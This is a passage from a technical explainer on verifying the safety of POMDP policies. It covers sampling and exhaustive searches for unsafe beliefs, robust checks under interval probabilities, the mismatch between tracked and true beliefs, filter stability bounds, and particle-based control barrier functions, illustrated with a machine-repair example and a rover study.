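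A finite sample of unsafe beliefs also cannot show that the remaining beliefs are safe. The paper's convergence theorem covers only the estimated values as the number of simulations goes to infinity, and doesn't give a number of simulations after which the search is complete. Conversely, an unsafe belief in the tree may never arise in practice. In the machine example, the backward search includes a belief of 0.9 seven steps before a violation, but starting from p = 0.05, the belief never exceeds 0.609 under the policy.

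### Can a finite-state controller replace an alpha-vector policy?

Yildiz and colleagues justify working with beliefs directly by claiming, too broadly, that a finite-state machine cannot approximate an alpha-vector policy because there are always arbitrarily many sequences on which the two act differently. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) makes nearly the opposite claim, also too broad, that any value function with finitely many alpha vectors has an equivalent finite-state controller.

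The invented policy with vectors (10, 0) for run and (8, 6) for repair runs the machine when p is at most 0.25. Starting from p = 0.05, every run with an alarm leads to a belief between 0.308 and 0.659, so the operator repairs next. That repair brings the belief to at most 0.220, even if the alarm sounds again, so the operator then runs the machine. After a quiet run the belief is at most 0.108, so the operator runs it again. The policy therefore follows the rule "repair once after a run with an alarm, otherwise run", which needs only two memory states.

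Other alpha-vector policies need unlimited memory. Suppose a machine either has a defect from the start or never develops one, each with probability ½. An inspector labels it "good" when p is at most 0.5 and "bad" otherwise. An alarm and a quiet reading cancel out, so the label depends on whether there have been more alarms than quiet readings, which no finite-state controller can track indefinitely.

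Over a fixed number of steps, though, a controller can always copy a policy exactly by using one memory state for each observation history. With two possible observations and ten actions to choose in sequence, that takes 1,023 memory states. Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search looks back only 10 or 20 steps, so an exact controller exists in that setting, but its size is the obstacle.

Designers who can choose the policy have less reason to worry. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finite-state controllers are enough to meet a threshold on the probability of staying safe. In their proof, the controller copies a safe policy for a fixed number of steps, and switches to a finite-memory plan as soon as it reaches a belief from which that plan is surely safe. The guarantee covers this controller but not the original policy. If the alpha-vector policy is already in use and cannot be changed, Yildiz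 and colleagues are right to analyse it directly.

### Searching every sequence up to a horizon

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) covers every possible sequence up to a horizon h instead of sampling. In its setting, an adversary picks each outcome from the possible ones, and a belief is only the set of possible states, called a support. The paper's tool, Verena, describes these sets with formulas, so states and actions can be real numbers.

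In one of their examples, a robot must pass through one of two doors in a wall, one spanning heights 0 to 1 and the other 2 to 3. It gets a single height reading, which is wrong by exactly 1 in an unknown direction. If it then changes its height by 1.5 minus the reading, it ends up at either 0.5 or 2.5, and both heights take it through a door.

Verena first computes the possible states after each history of up to h steps. It then works backwards, marking a history as winning if some action keeps every possible next state safe and leads to another winning history, whatever the observation. If the start is not winning, no strategy can guarantee safety for h steps, let alone forever. If the start is winning, safety can be guaranteed for h steps but may fail later, so Verena looks for a small set of memory variables that summarises the histories and tries to prove that a strategy using them is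 safe forever.

Verena solved 29 of 30 problems in drone control, robot navigation, spacecraft landing and network traffic, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Ten of the 30 problems had no winning strategy. Where Verena found a strategy, it needed to explore at most six steps. There is no general limit on the number of steps, however, and Pan and colleagues note that a game may have no winning strategy even though no finite horizon is enough to show this.

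Because these beliefs contain no probabilities, the method answers the question only for λ = 0. The machine fails this check before its first step, since a fault is already possible at p = 0.05. Verena also looks for a new strategy instead of checking an existing one. For an alpha-vector policy and a positive threshold, one can instead list every observation sequence and compute the exact belief after each. For the machine, this means checking 512 sequences over nine steps, and it is certain to find the violation that 100,000 simulations could miss. Storm's belief exploration is a similar option when the requirement limits the probability of ever being unsafe.

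### What to do after each outcome

If a search returns a sequence, the verifier should replay it from the initial belief in exact arithmetic, taking the policy's own action at each step. If every observation is possible and the final belief is forbidden, the policy is unsafe. A backward search may return a sequence that starts at some other belief. That sequence shows the policy is unsafe only if the verifier also finds a path to its starting point from the initial belief.

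If sampling finds no unsafe belief, whether the belief threshold holds remains undecided, and the next step is to list every sequence up to the longest horizon that can be computed. For a limit on the probability of failure, however, missions without a failure count as evidence. After N independent missions without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such missions.

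If a complete search reaches its horizon without finding a violation, the policy is safe for that many steps, which is enough if the mission ends by then. Otherwise, the verifier can extend the horizon or return to the certificate search and use these results. An invariant set must contain the beliefs the search reached and exclude those in the backward ranges. If a complete backward search stops finding new beliefs and has not found the initial one, the policy is safe for all time.

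Changing the policy starts at the last point in the counterexample where another action would have helped. For the machine at λ = 0.6, that is the run from 0.199. Lowering the limit for running the machine from 0.2 to 0.195 removes the nine-step violation, but the twelve alarms in a row still lead to 0.6002, because their last run starts from 0.192. With a limit of 0.19, a run leads to at most 0.598 and a repair to at most 0.308, so the policy is safe for all time. The whole policy should be checked again after each change, not just the sequence that prompted it.

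*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes this loop for learned policies. If a verifier supplies the counterexamples and the loop ends, the final policy is safe, but the loop may never end. For recurrent networks, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) extracts a finite-state controller from the network. It then uses a model checker to find the pairs of memory state and hidden state from which the controller is likely to fail, and improves the network for those pairs.

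Another option is to keep the policy and block its unsafe actions, which researchers call shielding. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) does this inside a planner by blocking any action that could take the agent out of a region where it can stay safe. For the machine, the rule that allows a run only at low beliefs is a shield. With a belief limit of 0.19, it makes every policy safe at λ = 0.6.

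Sometimes no repair is possible, as with any threshold below 0.308 for a machine that has to run. The designer must then change the machine, the alarm or the requirement.

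## When the model or the tracked belief is wrong

A safety proof applies only to the probabilities in the model and assumes that the agent tracks the exact belief. A deployed agent rarely meets both conditions. Engineers estimate the probabilities from data. If they test the alarm on 100 faulty machines and it sounds for 80 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the detection probability runs from about 0.71 to 0.87. Many agents also approximate the belief. A particle filter, for example, replaces it with many sample states, moves each one at random according to the model, and then resamples them according to how likely each one makes the latest observation.

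### Probabilities known only within an interval

An interval POMDP gives each uncertain probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. In their 2018 paper on uncertain POMDPs, Ahmadi and colleagues collect the unknown probabilities in a vector θ, which may lie anywhere in a set Θ, and write the belief update as f_a(b, θ, z). Their robust barrier theorem keeps the basic conditions at the start and on the forbidden beliefs, but now requires

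B(t, f_a(b, θ, z)) ≤ B(t − 1, b) for every θ in Θ,

as well as for every time, belief, action and observation. Since B cannot rise at any step, whatever θ is at that step, the proof also covers probabilities that change during the mission. The printed definition of Θ omits the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. This makes the check stricter than necessary, but still sound.

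The test for invariant polytopes also extends to intervals. The expression c · M(a, z)b, which must be non-negative for each face, is linear in each uncertain distribution when the others are held fixed. Its lowest value therefore occurs when every distribution is at an extreme point of its permitted range, so a verifier can repeat the test for each combination of extreme points. This works even though the set of possible new beliefs may not be convex. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of uncertain distributions.

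The self-restarting machine, which is safe at λ = 0.72 under any actions, remains safe at that threshold for every detection probability from 0.6 to 0.8. If the detection probability could be as high as 0.9, the threshold would have to rise to 0.75, because each alarm would be stronger evidence of a fault.

### The Mars rover study

Ahmadi and colleagues test their method on a rover that explores a 4 by 4 grid with two rocks. The rover knows where the rocks are but not whether each is good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points and sampling a bad one loses 10, so the rover first checks the rocks with a long-range sensor, which is less accurate at a distance. Leaving the grid on the right earns another 10 points. A sand dune runs along the bottom, and the rover's probability of falling off it should be below 10%.

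In the study, one rock is good and the other is bad. Under the first policy, the rover checks both from its starting position and leaves once it is confident. The probability of a correct reading is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the policy assumes 0.2. Under the second policy, the rover moves closer before checking. The probability is then between 0.32 and 0.42, and the policy assumes 0.42. The table gives the certified lower bounds on the belief in the correct rock types, alongside the worst-case values the study obtained with the model checkers PRISM and Storm.

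| Requirement | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, both rocks, step 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| First policy, both rocks, step 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Second policy, good rock, step 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second policy, bad rock, step 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The lower bounds in the table tighten as the degree rises and never exceed the model checkers' values, as valid lower bounds should. But they cannot hold after every possible observation sequence, as the theorem's bounds would. A noisy sensor can give the rover many wrong readings in a row, and each one lowers its belief in the correct types. If the rover starts with a belief of 0.25 in the correct pair, no lower bound above 0.25 can hold after every sequence. The figures are more likely to be averages over observations.

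The sensor intervals are also hard to interpret. If the sensor can report only "good" or "bad", a reading that is correct with probability 0.1 is very informative, because the rover can assume the opposite. A probability of 0.42 is close to a coin toss, so moving closer would make the sensor less informative. The dune requirement also doesn't match its stated aim, which was to keep the probability of a fall below 10%. The rover can observe its own position, so limiting its belief that it is in a slippery cell to 0.1 forbids it from ever entering one.

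A more general problem is that the rover uses the assumed sensor accuracy to decide when it is confident. The paper's model uses one belief both to select the action and to determine whether the requirement holds. If the real accuracy differs from the assumed one, the belief that should determine whether the requirement holds is different from the one the rover uses to select its action.

### Tracking two beliefs under a fixed policy

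Suppose the machine's alarm detects faults with probability 0.6, while the operator still assumes 0.8, and false alarms are as frequent as before. A quiet reading should now only halve the odds of a fault, but the operator divides them by 4. During a long run of quiet readings, the operator's belief settles at 1/27 (about 0.037) when it should be 1/9 (about 0.111). With the earlier costs of 1 for a repair and 20 for running a faulty machine, the operator keeps running the machine at an apparent expected cost of 0.74, when the correct expected cost is 2.22.

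This can invalidate a safety check that follows only one belief. Consider the policy "run if p is at most 0.04, otherwise repair", with λ = 0.4 and an initial belief of 0.03. If the policy could read the correct belief, a run would lead to at most 0.387 for any detection probability from 0.6 to 0.8, so the robust check would pass. But suppose the real detection probability is 0.6, and the operator hears three quiet readings and then an alarm while running the machine:

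| | Start | After quiet | After quiet | After quiet | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's belief | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.381 |
| Correct belief | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.410 |

The operator's belief stays below 0.04 until the alarm, so the policy keeps running the machine. The correct belief then exceeds the threshold, but the operator's does not. This sequence has a probability of about 0.11.

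A sound check must follow both beliefs. Write b̂ for the agent's belief and b for the belief under the true probabilities. After each observation z, the pair changes to

b̂′ = f̂_a(b̂, z) and b′ = f_a(b, z), where a = π(b̂).

Here f̂ uses the agent's probabilities and f uses the true ones. The policy is safe if no reachable pair has b(U) > λ. The designer must also specify what the agent does after an observation that is impossible in the agent's model, because b̂′ is then undefined.

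Tracking pairs doubles the number of variables. It also makes the corner test less convenient, because the two updates divide by different numbers and so usually map a segment of pairs to a curve. One remedy is to set a separate limit on the correct belief for each action of the policy. In the example, the correct belief is at most 0.123 whenever the operator runs the machine and at most 0.445 whenever the operator repairs it. No observation can break these limits when the detection probability is 0.6, so the policy is safe at λ = 0.445.

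The no-policy check holds even when the agent's tracked belief is wrong, because it covers every sequence of actions. Whatever the agent believes, its actions form one of those sequences, so the verifier only needs to track the correct belief. The self-restarting machine is therefore safe at λ = 0.72 even if the operator's belief is badly wrong, as long as the detection probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. But under a rule such as "run only when p is at most 0.2", safety depends on the tracked belief again, because the operator has to apply the rule to that belief.

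A finite-state controller also avoids it, because its actions depend on its memory instead of a belief. Consider the operator who runs the original machine after quiet and repairs it after an alarm. With a detection probability of 0.6, the correct belief is at most 1/9 after quiet and 3/7 after an alarm, so the threshold only needs to rise from 0.41 to 0.43.

### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

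A probability interval can stand for an unknown but constant probability or for one that varies from step to step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, give the example of a delivery drone that may drift off course. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind changes the probability during the flight. Under standard conditions, the two assumptions give the same worst-case value when the agent can see the state, but Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ when the agent can't see it.

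They also matter in the machine example. If the detection probability stays at 0.6, a long quiet spell followed by an alarm brings the correct belief that the machine is not working to about 0.43. If the detection probability is 0.6 during the quiet spell but 0.8 when the alarm sounds, that belief reaches about 0.5, because the quiet readings are weak evidence that the machine is working and the alarm is strong evidence that it is not.

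Much of the later work on robust POMDPs computes new policies instead of verifying existing ones. For example, *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) seeks a policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst probabilities in the intervals. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a given finite-state controller and computes how far every observation probability can shift before the controller's expected reward falls by more than a chosen amount. Allowing larger shifts can never improve the worst case, so the limit can be found by bisection.

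For each candidate shift, the program tracks the true state and the controller's memory, so it doesn't need a belief. If the sensor's errors may depend on the memory, the program can compute the worst case in polynomial time. Constant errors are a special case, so the resulting limit is also safe for them. In a small rover example, the limits were close, at 0.101 for memory-dependent errors and 0.108 for constant ones. The method for memory-dependent errors took about half an hour on a model with 16,385 states.

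The results show that policies differ widely in their sensitivity. In Tiger, a standard test problem in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, a shift of 0.0031 is enough to reduce the expected reward by 5%. In a 5 by 5 rock-sampling problem, the same relative loss requires a shift of 0.141. Kraske and colleagues also compare two inspection policies for factory parts, one designed for a sensor with 99% accuracy and the other for a sensor with about 90% accuracy. Both initially pass about 1 in 100 faulty parts, but the policy designed for the weaker sensor tolerates much more additional error.

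These limits apply to expected reward, which can encode the probability of ever being unsafe but not the belief threshold. They also assume that any observation with probability zero in the original model remains impossible, so they do not cover a sensor failure that produces such an observation.

### When filter errors fade and when they persist

If only the initial belief is wrong, the error often disappears. Suppose one observer of the original machine starts from p = 0.05 and another from p = 0.5, and both use the correct probabilities. After four runs with quiet readings, their beliefs are 0.037 and 0.042. Control theorists call this filter stability. It can occur because the system's random motion makes its starting state irrelevant, or because the observations reveal enough about the current state to correct the error.

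McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give a simple sufficient condition. Their measure for a transition table compares the distributions of the next state from two different states. For each possible next state, take the smaller of the two probabilities and add these up. The Dobrushin coefficient D_T is the lowest total over all pairs of states. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if two states have no next state in common. D_O is the same quantity for the observation table. If

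(1 − D_T)(2 − D_O) < 1

for every action, the expected distance between the correct belief and the wrongly started one shrinks by at least this factor at each step, under any policy. The wrong initial belief must give positive probability to every state that is actually possible.

The bound includes the factor 2 − D_O because an observation can increase the error. In a three-state example from McDonald and Yüksel, the two beliefs are (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). Their absolute differences sum to 0.30 before the observation and to 0.373 on average after it. The transitions must therefore bring the beliefs together more than the observations can drive them apart.

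For the self-restarting machine, D_T is 0.6 for a run and 0.9 for a repair, and D_O is 0.4. The factor is therefore at most 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, and after ten steps the expected error is at most about 1.2% of its initial value. For the original machine, D_T is only 0.1 for a run and the factor is 1.44, so the theorem does not guarantee that the error shrinks.

A different theorem covers that machine. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, make no assumption about the transitions. They require any two different beliefs to predict observation distributions that differ by at least a fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs. If an agent starts from a uniform belief instead of the correct one, the expected sum of absolute errors after t steps is then at most

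n(1 − γ⁴)^t,

where n is the number of states. For the original machine, γ is 0.6, so the expected error in p is below 0.01 after 34 steps, whatever the policy. If the observations carry no information and the state never changes, neither theorem applies and the initial error remains forever.

A wrong model creates a new error at every step, so the total error may not fade. The gap between 1/27 and 1/9 lasts as long as the alarm does not sound. But if the correct filter multiplies old errors by a factor c < 1 at each step, and each step adds an expected error of at most e, the total settles at no more than e/(1 − c). For the self-restarting machine, with c = 0.64, this bound is about 2.8e.

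*Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon* (Chigansky and van Handel, 2007) proves a similar result for systems that evolve in continuous time and can jump from any state to any other. The expected squared error stays bounded forever and tends to zero as the model approaches the true one. A wrong initial belief does not affect the long-run bound. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces 2 − D_O with 4 − 3D_O to allow for a wrong model. The self-restarting machine fails this stricter condition, with a value of 1.12, but the simpler argument above still bounds its error. The paper presents the condition as sufficient, not necessary.

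All these results bound the average error, but the belief threshold must hold after every observation sequence, so they cannot repair a belief-threshold proof by themselves. A guaranteed bound on the error would be enough, because if the tracked belief is always within e of the correct one, the verifier can follow the correct belief and allow any action that the policy takes at some belief within e of it.

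For the original machine with the limit of 0.2 for running it, the policy is safe at λ = 0.65 as long as the correct belief never exceeds 0.241 when the operator runs the machine. The check therefore tolerates an error of 0.041 at λ = 0.65, but only about 0.001 at λ = 0.61. If 1,000 particles were independent samples from the correct belief, the standard error near p = 0.2 would be about 0.013, so the filter would usually be accurate enough for λ = 0.65 but not for λ = 0.61. This doesn't prove safety even at λ = 0.65, because a proof needs a guarantee that the filter is always accurate enough.

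Some planning guarantees do not cover errors in the tracked belief. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) shows that planning with particles can come close to the best possible reward, but its theorem assumes that the agent updates its belief exactly between decisions.

### A safety filter that works during the mission

Vahs and colleagues use the particles to keep a robot safe, with a method based on control barrier functions. A control barrier function is positive in safe states, and the robot is restricted to controls that keep the function above zero. A belief control barrier function applies this restriction to most of the particles at once.

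Between measurements, the program records how close each particle has come to the unsafe region. It ranks the particles by this safety margin and selects the safest fraction, about 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk. With 8,000 particles and δ = 0.01, it selects 7,921. It then looks for a control that satisfies the barrier condition for every selected particle and is as close as possible to the one the robot would otherwise apply. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

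The probability guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If N + 1 values are independent draws from the same distribution, the last one is at most the r-th smallest of the first N with probability at least 1 − δ, where r is (N + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. So if the true state is drawn from the same distribution as the particles, keeping the selected particles safe should also keep the true state safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

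The theorem covers the whole interval between two measurements, provided that the quadratic program has a solution throughout. Over M intervals, the guarantee falls to (1 − δ)^M. It rests on three assumptions:

- After each measurement, the particles are independent samples from the true belief.
- The barrier function would keep the robot safe if it could see its state.
- A measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one.

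The last assumption rules out the kind of step that causes most violations in the machine example, where an alarm suddenly raises the belief in a fault. Vahs and colleagues report that they saw no such case in their experiments. The proof also has a gap. Conformal prediction requires the true state and the particles to be interchangeable, but they no longer are once the program chooses a control to suit the particles without using the true state. The effect is probably small when thousands of particles constrain a two-dimensional control.

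Vahs and colleagues combine this safety filter with a controller that moves the robot to places where it can learn its position. They ran 100 simulations in each of two environments and compared the method with two tree-search planners. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal and stayed safe throughout.

| Environment and method | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
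| Line, full method | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Line, no safety filter | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Line, best tree search | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Plane, full method | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Plane, no safety filter | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Plane, tree search | 0.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.00 |

The safety filter makes a large difference, because the most accurate measurements on the line are right next to the unsafe region. In a third environment, where the robot can find its position only by bumping into walls, it stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. Vahs and colleagues had to allow a risk of δ = 0.1 per interval there, because with a stricter limit the robot would not have moved from its initial belief. A full 10-second run has 50 measurements, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, probability of staying safe for the whole run. The evidence for safety there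 therefore comes from the simulations. The method also worked on a real robot that floats on air bearings, with 8,000 particles and 50 safety checks a second.

The program's main advantage over a proof made beforehand is that it can handle larger problems. It uses only the robot's current belief, so it works with continuous positions and thousands of particles, for which no one could compute an invariant set of beliefs. But its guarantee depends on finding a safe control at every moment, and the designer does not know in advance whether one will exist. A proof made beforehand can rule out situations where no safe control exists.

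Neither method on its own protects against a wrong model. In the bumper simulations, the sensor fails 1% of the time. If it failed more often than the robot's model specifies, the particles would no longer be samples from the true belief, and neither the probability guarantee nor a proof based on the wrong failure rate would hold.
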